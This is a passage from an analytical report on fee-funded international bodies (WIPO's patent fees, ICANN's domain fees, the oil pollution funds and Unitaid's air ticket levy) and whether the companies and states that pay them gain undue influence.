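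The UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services investigated the allegations. *WIPO Member States Seek Details Of UN Investigation On Alleged Misconduct* (Intellectual Property Watch, 2016) reports that the published summary of its findings concluded that Gurry had "directly influenced" the contract. The summary cited no evidence that he had tried to suppress an investigation and was inconclusive on the DNA allegations. Gurry neither confirmed nor denied the allegations but questioned the legality of the process.

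Under WIPO rules, a final report on the director general goes to the chairs of two of the agency's governing bodies. The two chairs decided to take no further action. They at first kept the full report from member states, then let delegates read it in a supervised room, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Gurry Speaks On Allegations For First Time As WIPO Members Discuss Actions* (2016). In September 2016, thirteen countries, including the United States, Germany, Nigeria and Pakistan, called for the report's release to all members in a *Joint Statement* (2016). On 7 October, the committee responsible for staff matters closed the case without disciplining the director general, a decision WIPO (2016) said was unanimous. Members turned instead to strengthening whistleblower protection, oversight and procurement rules, New reported in *Gurry Off The Hook, Investigation Ends, WIPO Says*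 (2016).

Fee income helped to protect Gurry because a large member could not pressure him in the usual way, by withholding funds. He also had political support that was unrelated to money. Member states elect the director general, and they gave Gurry a second term by consensus in 2014, when several of the allegations were already public. Pooley said that Australia had pressed hard for his re-election and that the United States agreed to stand aside.

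Members can also end a director general's tenure early if enough of them want to. In 2007 an internal WIPO investigation found that Gurry's predecessor, Kamil Idris, had misstated his age for more than two decades. Idris left the following year, before his term ended.

The fees may, however, have indirectly weakened member states' oversight. Pooley told Congress that a single individual in effect ran WIPO, with the tacit cooperation of the members who were supposed to act as its board. A government that contributes a million francs a year has little financial reason to study how the agency spends 350 million. A director general who controls that money can offer equipment, training and jobs to small states, whose votes count as much as any other country's. Brown's account of North Korea remains unproven, but the opportunity she described exists at any agency with plenty of its own income and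 one vote per country.

### The Lisbon dispute and the power to approve spending

Member states gave up most of their control over WIPO's income but kept their control over its spending. Gurry explained this to them in October 2015, as Saez reported in *At WIPO, A Singular Explanation Of A ‘Non-Unitary’ Budget* (2015). WIPO did not have to ask members for revenue, apart from the 5 per cent they then contributed, but it still needed them to approve its budget before it could spend.

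The United States was trying to use that power against the Lisbon system, which protects product names tied to a place, such as Roquefort cheese. American officials consider such protection harmful to trade. Earlier that year, the Lisbon members had adopted a new treaty, the Geneva Act, that extended this protection. Other WIPO members could attend the negotiations, but only the 28 Lisbon members could vote. The United States then asked the PCT Assembly to bar WIPO from using PCT income to cover the Lisbon system's costs without the Assembly's consent.

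The sum in dispute was 1.523 million francs over two years, out of a WIPO budget of 707 million. But the budget needed consensus, and members reached a deal only in a late-night session. Saez and New (2015) report in *WIPO Assembly Agrees Budget For 2016/2017* that the Lisbon members promised measures to eliminate their deficit, and that the unions funded by dues would lend them money if those measures fell short. Lisbon's members also doubled their registration fee to 1,000 francs, although WIPO staff had calculated that the system needed a fee of 3,350 francs to cover its costs.

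Vladimir Yossifov, who chaired the Lisbon Union, observed that the Hague system for designs also regularly lost money, but the United States had not complained. This suggests that the United States objected mainly to the Lisbon treaty itself. The cross-subsidy gave it a reason to raise the treaty in a forum where its agreement was necessary.

Two years later, the United States set three conditions for approving the 2018/19 budget, according to Saez (2017), in *US Firm On WIPO Budget Demands*. The Lisbon Union had to address its deficit, members had to keep discussing how WIPO divided costs between its unions, and WIPO was to set aside no money for a conference to negotiate a new treaty unless every member agreed to hold it. The third condition would have given each state a veto over future treaty-making.

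Many countries defended the existing system. Switzerland pointed out that training, technical assistance and committee work on new rules make no profit, so a rule that every activity must pay for itself would leave them without money. The African Group objected to placing any precondition on treaty conferences.

The 2015 decision gave the United States a statement of principle but little financial gain, as the current budget shows. The Lisbon system still charges 1,000 francs, and its projected deficit has grown to 3.3 million francs. The Hague system's projected deficit is nearly seven times larger. WIPO still divides shared costs by ability to pay, and patent fees continue to support the rest of the organisation.

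In 2025 the United States tried and failed to remove references to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for reducing poverty and protecting the environment, from the 2026/27 budget. Member states approved the budget that July, according to WIPO's *Results, Budget, Risk and Performance*, and the final text includes an annex on WIPO's contribution to the goals. Article 57 gives a government little to gain by holding out in such a dispute, because spending would continue at the old level. The budget rose from 857.3 million francs in 2024/25 to 885.1 million in 2026/27, so a deadlock would have left WIPO with only about 3 per cent less.

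All this was control by member states, and most of it was legitimate. The United States argued its case in the proper assembly and either accepted compromises or lost. Its 2017 demand is harder to defend, because the country used a deficit of about 0.2 per cent of the budget to seek a veto over treaties.

### Pressure from the companies that pay

Patent applicants have pressed WIPO too, usually through their governments. In 1997 WIPO's members reduced the PCT fee, and observers widely attributed the decision to industry pressure (Scherer, 2004, *WIPO Proposal for PCT Fee Increase rejected*). In 2004 WIPO's staff proposed raising the fee by 12 per cent, from 1,400 francs to 1,570, because applications had fallen short of the forecast and the staff expected a gap of 70 million francs.

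The United States, Japan and South Korea opposed the fee increase. Most developing countries supported it because their inventors would pay little of it and because these countries feared cuts in technical assistance without it. American applicants were then filing about 45,000 PCT applications a year, while China, the largest user among developing countries, filed about 1,000.

The American Intellectual Property Law Association, which represents patent lawyers, did not object to spending some income from the Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT) on development, but argued for limits on what applicants should have to support. The head of the US patent office, Jon Dudas, told the association's annual meeting that less than a third of the fee went on running the PCT. A Latin American delegate responded to such arguments by saying that industry pays for what it gets, but that payment gives it no right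 to define WIPO's programmes.

The opponents were concerned about WIPO's management as well as their own interests. WIPO's staff had justified the increase in two pages, only a few weeks after telling governments that they did not plan one. Delegates from both rich and poor countries called the organisation lavish, and the Assembly rejected the increase. A year later, UN inspectors found that WIPO had no method for calculating the cost of an application. It charged about 1,400 francs "without either the client or the secretariat knowing what the amount represents."

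On 20 December 2004, chief patent counsel from thirteen large American and European companies wrote to WIPO's director general. Hennessey (2005), in *Trilateral End Run*, reports that they objected to the use of PCT fees for WIPO's general operations and warned that companies were evaluating their use of the system. Hennessey read this as a thinly veiled threat to leave. He noted that applicants from the United States, Japan and the countries of the European Patent Office filed 80 per cent of PCT applications, so a joint departure would have been serious. The three patent offices were also planning to discuss harmonising patent law outside WIPO, where developing countries could not add their own subjects to the agenda.

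The companies kept using the PCT, and annual applications rose from more than 100,000 in 2001 to about 233,000 in 2016. A company that left in protest would have saved its fee but lost the extra time the PCT gave it, while its competitors kept theirs.

Applicants had more success through their governments. By 2007 WIPO had a surplus of tens of millions of francs, and the United States proposed cutting the fee by 15 per cent, New reported in *US To Seek 15 Percent Cut In WIPO Patent Fees* (2007). The United States promised that development work would not suffer. In July 2008 the basic fee fell by 5 per cent, from 1,400 francs to 1,330.

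The 2008 fee schedule is still in force. The basic fee has stayed the same while prices and salaries have risen, and WIPO has grown because applicants have filed more. The applicants who pay the fee have some power, since they have kept it from rising for eighteen years, but they have never managed to stop the cross-subsidy.

### How concentrated the payers are

Whether WIPO has many payers or few depends on whether one counts countries or companies. In 2024, applicants from five countries filed 78 per cent of PCT applications:

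| Country of origin | Applications in 2024 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| China | 70,160 | 25.6% |
| United States | 54,087 | 19.7% |
| Japan | 48,397 | 17.7% |
| South Korea | 23,851 | 8.7% |
| Germany | 16,721 | 6.1% |

The top three countries account for 63 per cent of patent applications. If their applicants pay the average fee, they supply nearly half of WIPO's total income. The United States and China together owe 42 per cent of the UN's regular budget, so WIPO's income is about as concentrated by country as the UN's.

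WIPO's fee income is spread across many companies. The largest applicant under the Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT), the Chinese telecommunications firm Huawei, had about 6,600 applications published in 2024, or some 2.4 per cent of the year's filings. PCT fees are about three-quarters of WIPO's income, so Huawei supplied less than 2 per cent of the total. Losing Huawei would reduce filings by only slightly more than the 1.9 per cent fall in 2023, which WIPO managed. No company has the financial leverage over WIPO that the United States has over the UN.

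The fees probably give WIPO so much protection mainly because each applicant decides for itself whether an invention is worth patenting abroad, and thousands of separate decisions don't amount to a collective demand. Companies gain political influence when an association or a government speaks for them, as in 2004. A government can vote and bargain on their behalf, but it can't easily withhold their fees.

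Chinese applicants once filed about 1,000 applications a year. They now file more than any other country's applicants, and WIPO expects them to file 75,000 in 2027, against 52,400 for Americans. A fee increase, which cost China almost nothing in 2004, would now fall more on Chinese companies than on any other country's. The Chinese government may come to care about WIPO's efficiency for the same reasons the American government did.

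### Does WIPO serve patent owners?

In a 2003 critique of WIPO published for the Quaker United Nations Office, Sisule Musungu and Graham Dutfield argued that reliance on PCT fees made WIPO's staff attentive to the companies that file patents, at the expense of developing countries. Scherer reports that several government delegations similarly thought in 2004 that WIPO behaved as if it served a private constituency because so much of its budget came from the PCT.

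WIPO's current budget offers some support for this. Director General Daren Tang's foreword describes WIPO as unique among UN agencies in serving the private sector directly. The budget lists a fall in filings among the main risks to the organisation, and the planned response is more marketing and better service for applicants. One of its stated priorities is marketing "to drive growth and revenue" from the filing systems. Because the fee is frozen and costs are rising, WIPO needs more patent applications every year.

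WIPO checks the formalities of patent applications and publishes them, but national offices decide which inventions deserve protection. Any temptation to grant too many patents to earn more fees is therefore a problem for those offices. If WIPO has a bias of its own, it would appear in the advice it gives governments and the treaties it promotes.

The evidence against Musungu and Dutfield's position on treaties has grown since they wrote. In 2004 Argentina and Brazil proposed that WIPO give development more weight. Hennessey described such moves at the time as turning WIPO into a "welfare agency" and predicted that PCT applicants would pay for them. In 2007 WIPO's members adopted the Development Agenda, 45 recommendations on technical assistance, rule-making and other work. Applicants pay for much of this work, as Hennessey predicted. The 207 million francs of development spending includes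 4.5 million for projects under the agenda.

A treaty on genetic resources goes more directly against the wishes of many patent owners. Developing countries had long complained that companies patented inventions based on their plants and traditional knowledge without acknowledging the source, and they wanted applicants to have to disclose it. In 2005 Hennessey listed this duty among the subjects that the American, European and Japanese patent offices found distasteful and wanted to avoid. WIPO's members adopted it in a treaty in May 2024, and the agency's current priorities include bringing that treaty into force. The treaty is a compromise, since a country may not revoke a patent merely because the applicant failed to disclose a source, unless there was fraud. But if the payers had captured WIPO, its staff would probably not have worked on the treaty for two decades.

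The development spending is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Much of it helps countries write patent laws, run patent offices and train people to use them. This may be just what a poor country wants, but it also helps foreign companies that hope to enforce their patents there. A critic can therefore accept the budget figures and still think that the spending leads developing countries to see patents as patent owners do.

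WIPO's promotion of patents is not in itself a sign of funder capture. Under its 1967 founding convention, WIPO must promote the protection of intellectual property throughout the world, so it would presumably promote patents even if governments paid for everything. The Development Agenda was partly an attempt to change how WIPO understood its task, and it succeeded because developing countries had the votes. Fee income limited how far the largest contributors could punish WIPO for the result.

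## Domain registration fees at ICANN

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is a non-profit company in California that keeps the internet's names unique. When someone types an address ending in .org, their computer uses a short master file, the root zone, to find the machines that hold the list of .org names. ICANN coordinates what goes into that file and decides which new generic endings (those that are not country codes) to add. ICANN has no member states, so it collects no dues. Unlike WIPO, which charges fees under a treaty, it charges them under contracts.

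Registries and registrars sign those contracts. A registry runs a domain ending and keeps the list of names registered under it. Verisign, an American company, runs .com and .net, and the non-profit Public Interest Registry runs .org. A registrar, such as GoDaddy, sells names to the public and pays the registry a wholesale price for each one. Registries and registrars both pay ICANN and recover the money from their customers.

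ICANN can insist on payment because almost nobody can reach addresses whose domain ending is missing from the root zone. As with the ITU's satellite filing fees, a company can avoid ICANN's fees only by staying out of the business, so they work much like a levy on the number of years of registration sold.

ICANN collects little from registries that have no contract requiring them to pay, such as those that run country endings like .de and .ch. Most country endings are older than ICANN, and their operators never accepted compulsory fees. These operators use the same root zone and pay what they choose. In the year to June 2026 they gave ICANN a total of $2.3 million, according to Domain Brief's *ICANN nimmt mehr ein und gibt für das gTLD-Programm 39 Millionen Dollar*. The German registry gave $130,000 for more than 17 million names, or less than one cent a name. The contribution for Switzerland's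 .ch fell by half, to $12,000.

### What one .com renewal yields

ICANN raised most of its rates in 2025. ICANN (2025) gave the old and new rates in its budget for fiscal 2026, the year that ran from July 2025 to June 2026:

| Charge | Old rate | Current rate |
|---|---|---|
| Registry: fixed fee per ending, per year | $25,000 | $25,750 |
| Registry: fee per name, per year | $0.25 | $0.2575 |
| Registrar: accreditation fee, per year | $4,000 | $4,000 |
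| Registrar: fee per name, per year | $0.18 | $0.20 |
| Registrars together: shared fee, per year | $3.42 million | $3.80 million |

ICANN charges its per-name fees on each new registration, renewal or transfer. If a bakery renews its .com name for one year, its registrar pays Verisign the wholesale price, which had reached $10.26 by September 2024, and pays ICANN 20 cents. Verisign then pays ICANN 25.75 cents if the standard rate applies to .com, or 25 cents if the old rate still does. ICANN receives 45 to 46 cents in total, less than 5 per cent of the wholesale price.

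ICANN charges a fee per domain name rather than a share of the price, so it earns nothing extra when a registry raises its prices. It might lose a little, because some owners would let their names lapse. This matters when judging the disputes over .org and .com prices.

The fixed fee costs small registries the most per name. A registry running a top-level domain with 5,000 names pays $5.15 a name in fixed fees alone, more than ten times what ICANN receives for the bakery's domain name.

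ICANN raised its fees in 2025 after spending $155 million and taking in $150 million in fiscal 2024. It had already laid off staff in May 2024 and frozen pay for the following year. Registries' rates rose by 3 per cent in January 2025, and in July ICANN ended a 10 per cent discount that registrars had received since 2010. It said that both increases would cover inflation and would not pay for new work. The standard registry contract lets ICANN keep raising registries' fees with inflation at its discretion. WIPO has no such rule, and its basic patent fee has not risen since 2008.

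### Income and reserves

ICANN (2025) reported income of $155 million for fiscal 2025, $10 million above budget. In May 2026, ICANN (2026) projected $169 to 172 million for fiscal 2026. The audited total was $174.4 million, Domain Brief reports, or about $171 million without the $3.1 million in application fees for new domain endings. Registries paid $97.8 million and registrars $67.3 million, together 95 per cent of the audited total.

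The higher rates added only about $6 million to income in fiscal 2026. Most of the growth came from an unexpected rise in registrations. *Happy new year expected for domain industry, says ICANN* (Murphy, 2026) reported that ICANN had raised its forecast for the newer domain endings from 33.1 million transactions to 43.1 million in about seven months. For fiscal 2027, ICANN has budgeted a cautious $165 million and plans no fee increase, but it expects to need one from January 2029.

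ICANN's ordinary operations ended fiscal 2026 with a surplus of $18.4 million. Unlike the UN under its old rule on credits, ICANN does not have to return any of this money to those who paid it.

ICANN also has a reserve, which stood at $222 million in April 2026. The following month its board set a target of 16 months' spending and a maximum of 21. At the planned spending of $161 million a year, the target is about $215 million and the maximum about $282 million. Those who commented on the plan did not agree on a figure, but they were generally concerned that the reserve should not grow too large. Any excess over the maximum need not go back to the companies that paid it. A finance official said at a briefing recorded by ICANN (2026) that ICANN could move it to a fund for large projects.

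Registries and registrars are unlikely to gain much leverage over ICANN by withholding fees. If they all stopped paying, ICANN could operate on its reserve for more than a year without borrowing, and it would have a contractual right to the unpaid fees.

### Dependence on Verisign

A joint strike is not the most likely danger, though, because one registry and one registrar supplied 38 per cent of ICANN's income in fiscal 2026. The accounts don't name them, but they are almost certainly Verisign and GoDaddy. In the year to June 2022, Verisign paid over a third of ICANN's revenue, including $49 million for .com and .net, and GoDaddy paid $11.2 million, according to Domain Incite's *ICANN spends $5 million more than planned in first fiscal half*. If the two companies split the 2026 total in the same proportion, Verisign paid about $54 million, or 31 per cent of ICANN's income.

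That is a larger share than the United States owes to the UN's regular budget, and far more than the roughly 2 per cent that Huawei supplies to WIPO. Judged by payer concentration alone, ICANN looks highly vulnerable to funder capture.

However, Verisign can't easily use its share as a threat, because withholding its fees would breach the contract that gives it .com, which is most of its business. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Verisign Q3 2026* (2026) puts the company's revenue at $443 million for a single quarter, two and a half times what ICANN takes in over a year. ICANN can't easily replace Verisign either, because the contract gives Verisign a strong presumption of renewal as long as it keeps to the terms. Since each depends on the other, neither is likely to cut the other off suddenly, and Verisign has to exert its influence by negotiating the contract's terms.

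### Who can refuse a fee or a budget

ICANN needs registrars' consent to part of what it charges them. Under the Registrar Accreditation Agreement, the contract that every registrar signs, ICANN's board proposes the variable fees (the 20 cents per name and the shared fee) each year. Registrars that together pay two-thirds of all registrar fees must expressly approve them, so a group that pays more than a third can block them. GoDaddy's $11.2 million would be about a fifth of the registrar fees that ICANN budgeted for fiscal 2025, which would not be enough to block the variable fees alone.

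ICANN budgeted $46.4 million from these fees for fiscal 2026, nearly a third of its operating income. If the registrars vote no, the registries' contracts let ICANN bill the registries for the variable fees instead. The registries may pass the cost on to the registrars, who would then probably pay about the same amount. The registrars' vote therefore can't cut off ICANN's funding, but it lets them protest and may get them a better hearing before the board settles on a rate.

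The registries and registrars that pay ICANN's fees do not approve its budget. The board adopts it, and a body called the Empowered Community then has 28 days to consider rejecting it. The community consists of five groups. Four represent governments, individual internet users, country-code domains and the regional registries that allocate IP addresses. The fifth makes policy for generic domains such as .com, and includes registries, registrars, businesses and non-commercial users. A rejection needs the support of four groups and fails if more than one objects, so neither governments nor registries and registrars can block a budget alone.

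Even if the community rejected a budget, the damage would be limited because a caretaker budget would replace it. ICANN would stop advertising new jobs, cut travel, meetings and professional services by 10 per cent, and leave out the disputed item if it could be separated. In the fiscal 2026 budget, those cuts would have come to about $3.4 million over a full year, or roughly 2 per cent of spending. The community can therefore stop a project while staff are still paid. WIPO's treaty gives its staff similar protection but gives objectors no way to remove an individual item.

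### Seats for the companies that pay

Unlike WIPO's applicants, ICANN's payers vote on policy. The Generic Names Supporting Organization develops policy for generic domain endings, and its council votes in two houses. Registries and registrars elect three councillors each and dominate one house. Trademark owners, other businesses, internet providers and non-commercial users share the other. To become binding policy, a proposal normally needs two-thirds of both houses, or three-quarters of one and a majority of the other, so it fails if the registries and registrars vote together against it.

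They have much less weight on the board, which has sixteen voting members. Their house chooses one.

The council seats are defensible because the companies have to carry out the policies and know which ones will break something. Still, regulators rarely let firms vote on their own obligations, and the seats give the companies that fund ICANN more influence than their money alone would.

The fees also support people who argue against those who pay them. ICANN set aside $59 million of its $150 million operating budget in fiscal 2026 for "Community and Engagement", which includes public meetings and support for the groups that advise it. ICANN pays for some participants from consumer and civil-society groups to travel to meetings. This cross-subsidy is perhaps the most useful one in the system, since few of these groups could afford to attend three meetings a year on different continents.

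ICANN received 181 comments on its fiscal 2027 plans from six groups and two individuals, and compiled and answered them in its *Public Comment Summary Report* (2026). The registries asked ICANN to give enough money to the periodic reviews of its performance, and insisted that only the policy organisation in which they sit could change how it makes policy. They did not demand cuts. The non-commercial group wanted ICANN to treat civil-society participation as "core governance infrastructure". These comments suggest that the fee-payers care more about keeping their role in making the rules than about lowering their fees.

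ICANN has also used a fee to discourage a practice that some of its own fee-paying registrars profited from. Registrars may cancel a new name within a few days for a refund, and some once registered names by the million, tested which ones attracted advertising income, and cancelled the rest. ICANN now charges 20 cents for each cancellation above a monthly threshold. The charge is meant to make the practice unprofitable, so ICANN budgets no income from it.

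### The .org price cap

Accusations that ICANN favours those who pay its fees have centred on three decisions, all made within ten months of each other. The first concerned .org, the ending that many charities use. Until 2019 the Public Interest Registry could raise its wholesale price, then just under $10, by no more than 10 per cent a year. In March 2019 ICANN proposed a new contract without the limit. More than 3,000 people and organisations commented, nearly all of them objecting, but ICANN signed the contract on 30 June.

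Critics argued that a registry could exploit established charities because they can't easily move to another domain ending. A charity that moved would have to change its email addresses and printed material, and would lose visitors who knew the old address. ICANN replied that the new contract followed the standard one for newer endings, which has no price caps, and that more than a thousand other endings now competed for customers. Owners would also get six months' notice of a price increase and could renew for up to ten years at the old price.

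The registrar Namecheap challenged the decision through an independent review. In December 2022 the review panel found that ICANN had broken its own bylaws in how it reached the decision, partly by not being open enough. The panel recommended that the board reconsider whether price caps served the public interest, but it did not restore the cap.

ICANN had no obvious financial motive, because it would receive the same 25 cents for each .org name whatever the registry charged. The roughly ten million .org names brought in about $2.5 million a year from the registry, less than 2 per cent of ICANN's income, so the Public Interest Registry was in no position to threaten it. A more likely explanation is that ICANN negotiates contracts in private with registries, while the people who own names can only comment afterwards. This is a serious bias towards the regulated firm, but it would exist even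 if registries paid nothing.

### The .org sale

Five months after ICANN removed the price cap, the Internet Society, the non-profit parent of the Public Interest Registry, agreed to sell the registry to Ethos Capital for $1.135 billion. Ethos was a new private-equity firm advised by Fadi Chehadé, a former head of ICANN. Charities and digital-rights groups campaigned against the sale because they feared that an owner with investors to repay would raise prices now that the cap was gone. Ethos offered to limit increases to an average of 10 per cent a year for eight years.

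ICANN's contract with the registry let it refuse a change of control, and on 30 April 2020 the board did so. It objected to replacing a non-profit with a company that would answer to investors, and to the $360 million of debt the registry would carry after the sale. Ethos accused ICANN of overstepping its role.

The refusal counts against the idea that ICANN does whatever registries want, since the buyer, the seller and the registry all supported the deal. The case is less impressive because ICANN would have collected the same fees from either owner, so it lost no money by refusing. ICANN was also under pressure from the attorney general of California, Xavier Becerra, whose office supervises non-profits in the state, including ICANN. Two weeks before the vote, he had written to ICANN urging it to reject the sale. Earned income gave ICANN no protection against that kind of pressure, though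 many people welcomed the pressure in this case.

### The .com price agreement and Verisign's $20 million

An agreement between the US Department of Commerce and Verisign, ICANN's largest payer, long froze the wholesale price of .com domains at $7.85. In 2018 the department loosened the agreement to allow increases of up to 7 per cent in four of every six years. ICANN and Verisign then amended their own contract to match, and signed the change in March 2020. In a separate letter of intent, Verisign promised ICANN an extra $20 million over five years for work on the security and stability of the domain name system.

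ICANN received more than 9,000 comments on its 2020 proposal to let Verisign raise .com prices, and most were hostile. Domain investors and several registrars saw the $20 million that Verisign would pay ICANN as a reward for agreeing to the increases. ICANN replied that it does not regulate prices and that the US government had already decided how much Verisign could charge for .com domains. It said it would spend the money on security and report how it was spent.

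Verisign made all four increases that the change allowed, raising the price of a .com name from $7.85 to $10.26. If about 170 million of the 182.5 million names it runs are in .com, the extra $2.41 per name brings in roughly $400 million a year. ICANN's $4 million a year was about 1 per cent of that.

Of the three cases, this one comes closest to fee-payer capture, because the payer gave the regulator money as part of the same negotiations, but this does not prove capture. ICANN's earlier contract with Verisign obliged it to negotiate in good faith over changes that would bring the two agreements into line, so a refusal might have ended in court. The payment was also less than 3 per cent of ICANN's income, a low price for a concession of that size if ICANN was selling one. ICANN could have declined the money without affecting its ordinary budget. Because it accepted, it is impossible to tell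 whether the payment bought its decision.

The payments ended in December 2025. ICANN's fiscal 2027 budget includes nothing to replace them, and growth in ordinary registrations has more than made up for the loss.

### What governments gave up and what they kept

Governments pay ICANN no membership fees, so none can cut off its income as the United States cut off the UN's. Voluntary contributions from country-code domain registries, some of which governments control, make up little more than 1 per cent of its revenue. When Ukraine asked ICANN in February 2022 to remove Russia's country-code domains from the root zone, ICANN refused within days and said that its role was to keep the internet working for everyone. A body that depended on Western contributions would have found it harder to refuse. However, ICANN also had strong reasons of principle to refuse, and nobody tested what it would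 have done under financial pressure.

For its first eighteen years, ICANN combined independent income with close supervision by one government. It managed the root zone under a contract with the US Department of Commerce. ICANN received no money under the contract, but the department could give the work to someone else. In 2005 ICANN was about to approve .xxx, a domain ending for pornography sites, when the department asked it to wait because of public objections. ICANN rejected the application and approved the ending only in 2011, after a review panel criticised the rejection. In March 2012 the department cancelled the competition for the next contract because no bidder, including ICANN, met its requirements. ICANN won the second competition that July.

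The US government let the contract lapse on 30 September 2016. The Empowered Community dates from that change, because someone had to be able to overrule the board once the department no longer could. Fees had funded ICANN all along, but it became independent of the United States only through this legal change, which followed years of pressure from other governments and ICANN's own participants.

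Governments can still give formal advice, which ICANN's board can reject only with a 60 per cent vote. The United States has additional influence because ICANN is subject to American law and the Department of Commerce still has its agreement with Verisign. Through that agreement, the US government can influence the price of the product that supplies nearly a third of ICANN's income, without paying ICANN or holding a seat on its board.

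### Application fees for new endings

ICANN has a second source of income, which is much larger but much less regular. Companies, cities and communities can apply to run a new domain ending, but only when ICANN opens a round of applications. It did so in 2012 and again from 30 April to 12 August 2026. The fee in the 2026 round was $227,000 per application.

ICANN's *Application Statistics* (2026) counted 1,615 applications from 481 applicants in October. North America supplied 198 of the applicants and Africa seven. CircleID's *ICANN Confirms 1,610 New gTLD Applications as Contention Falls Ahead of Evaluation* puts the number of applications at 1,610 after the early checks. Domain Brief's *Die Bewerbungsgebühren lassen ICANNs Mittel auf 890 Millionen Dollar steigen* reports that ICANN's fund for the programme rose from $15.3 million to $359.9 million between July and September, about twice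 what ICANN normally earns in a year.

ICANN treats nearly all of these application fees as unearned, because it still has to evaluate the applications. It intends the fees to cover the cost of the round and no more, but setting them at the right level is difficult when nobody knows how many people will apply. ICANN planned for 2,000 applications and received about a fifth fewer. It had spent $63 million on preparations by the time the round opened. ICANN keeps the fees in a separate fund, because a body that used them for salaries would have to hire people one year and dismiss them the next.

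If money is left over after the round, the board will decide what to do with it. One commenter on the fiscal 2027 plans worried about how a large surplus would fit with ICANN's non-profit status. The last round also left a surplus, from auctions ICANN held when several applicants wanted the same domain ending and could not settle the matter themselves. Verisign financed the winning bid of $135 million for .web in 2016, which made up more than half of the auction total. ICANN reserved the auction money for grants and has been slow to spend it. In June 2026 it still held $238.5 million, having paid out just under $4 million in grants over the previous year.

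The round also gives ICANN a financial reason to approve applications, because each new domain ending will bring in at least $25,750 a year. If all 1,610 applications succeeded, which they won't, the fixed fees alone would total $41 million a year, nearly a quarter of ICANN's present income. ICANN's finance staff assume that supervising the new endings will cost as much as the fees bring in. If they are right, ICANN will gain little from approving a weak applicant, but it won't know until after the first new endings go live, which it expects in fiscal 2028 at the earliest.

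## Levies on an industry: oil, air tickets, shipping and online platforms

Companies pay WIPO and ICANN because they want a patent application processed or a domain name registered. An oil refinery can unload a tanker without help from the funds that compensate victims of oil spills, so it has no commercial reason to pay their levy, and a government has to make it pay.

A levy therefore can't free an international body from states altogether. It can still make the body more independent if states find it hard to interrupt or redirect the money once the levy exists. Four levies, one of which is still only a proposal, differ a good deal in this respect:

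| | Oil pollution funds | Unitaid's air ticket levy | Proposed charge on ship emissions | EU fee on online platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Companies that receive over 150,000 tonnes of oil a year | Air passengers | Ships whose fuel is too polluting | Platforms with at least 45 million users a month in the EU |
| Who sets the rate? | An assembly of member states | Each participating government | Member states, by amending a treaty | The European Commission, under a legal ceiling |
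| Who collects? | The funds, by direct invoice | Airlines, for their governments | A new international fund | The Commission |
| Who approves the spending? | The same assembly | Each government decides how much to pass on | A governing board that reports to member states | The Commission, which reports its costs to the EU's parliament and governments |
| What can a payer do? | Refuse, and risk legal action | Not fly | Buy cleaner fuel or avoid participating ports | Sue |

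### The oil pollution funds

After the tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, governments adopted treaties that divide the cost of a spill between shipowners and the oil industry. Under the current version, according to an explanatory note published by the Fuels Industry Association of South Africa, a shipowner is liable for pollution even when not at fault and must carry insurance, but can normally limit that liability to an amount based on the ship's tonnage. If the damage exceeds that amount, victims can claim from the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds.

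The main fund, the 1992 Fund, charges any company or public body that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude oil and heavy fuel oil by sea in a member state in a year. Each member state reports who received oil and how much. IOPC Funds (2025) explains that the fund's director then invoices each receiver, which pays the fund directly. The government owes nothing unless it has volunteered to pay.

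An assembly of member states decides each year how much money the fund needs. The rate per tonne is that sum divided by the total tonnes of oil received. In November 2025, the assembly decided to raise £8 million for running costs and smaller claims. Receivers had reported about 1.445 billion tonnes for 2024, including some estimates, so the rate was £0.0055 a tonne. The assembly also raised £26.5 million for three large spills, each with its own account and rate.

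A refinery that received 10 million tonnes in every relevant year would have owed about £55,000 for the general account and £181,000 for the three spills. That is 2.4 pence a tonne, for oil worth several hundred pounds a tonne. The charge for a large spill depends on how much oil a company received in the year before the accident, so the company can't reduce its share by importing less afterwards.

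The fund asks for money only when it needs it. It raised nothing for its general account in 1999, 2005, 2009 or 2020. It also returns any money left over after it has settled all the claims from a large spill. Receivers paid £118 million after the tanker Erika sank off France in 1999 and later got £51.2 million back. ICANN, by contrast, may keep its surplus. An organisation that returns its surplus has less chance to grow beyond its purpose, but it also has smaller reserves to draw on if payments stop.

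National law makes the invoices enforceable. In the United Kingdom, the Merchant Shipping Act 1995, in *Part VI Prevention of Pollution*, makes the importer or receiver liable to pay. It treats a group of companies as one person, so a large importer can't avoid paying by splitting into subsidiaries that each stay below 150,000 tonnes. In Canada, the national Ship-source Oil Pollution Fund pays the bill on behalf of receivers, who have not contributed to that fund since 1976, according to its *Contribution System*. The director's report in IOPC Funds' *Annual Report 2021* (2022) described the number of receivers that failed to pay as even smaller than the "extremely small percentage" of states that failed to report.

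According to Franczak and Abrar, the oil industry accepted this because in return companies got a cap on what shipowners owe, standard procedures for claims, and a way to share the cost of rare disasters across the whole industry. Måns Jacobsson, who directed the funds from 1985 to 2006, called the arrangement "a mutual insurance company for oil pollution incidents". The comparison is apt because a receiver pays a small and fairly predictable sum each year towards the cost of an accident that could involve its own cargo.

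Member states also reduced the levy for one large payer. A supplementary fund, which provides extra compensation in states that join it, initially capped the share paid by companies in any one country at 20 per cent of the total. Japan reported 31.64 per cent of the oil when the fund first raised money in 2006, so its companies paid just over half as much per tonne as companies elsewhere, which made up the difference. The cap lapsed in 2010, once the reported oil passed a billion tonnes. The cap probably made it easier for Japan to join, and it also reduced the share of the fund's income that came from a single country.

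The oil funds show that states can run a compulsory international levy for decades without routing the money through their treasuries. They are weaker evidence that such a levy could fund a regulator. The funds don't license refineries or inspect tankers, so a company that captured them would gain little beyond smaller payments to victims. Companies would have much more reason to resist paying a body that could shut down their operations.

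### Unitaid and the air ticket levy

Unitaid, an international health agency, pays for new medicines and tests for diseases such as HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. Its levy is a small charge that participating governments add to air tickets, with higher rates for business and first class. The levy began in 2006, when France and Brazil led a group of governments that wanted a source of health funding outside their ordinary aid budgets.

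Millions of airline passengers pay the levy, none of them enough to have any influence over Unitaid, but the money reaches Unitaid through governments. Airlines collect the levy and hand it to national authorities. In France, the civil aviation authority passed it on to a development fund, separate from the general budget, that the French Development Agency managed. Franczak and Abrar report that France raised about €370 million in 2023 and sent €210 million of it, about 57 per cent, to Unitaid.

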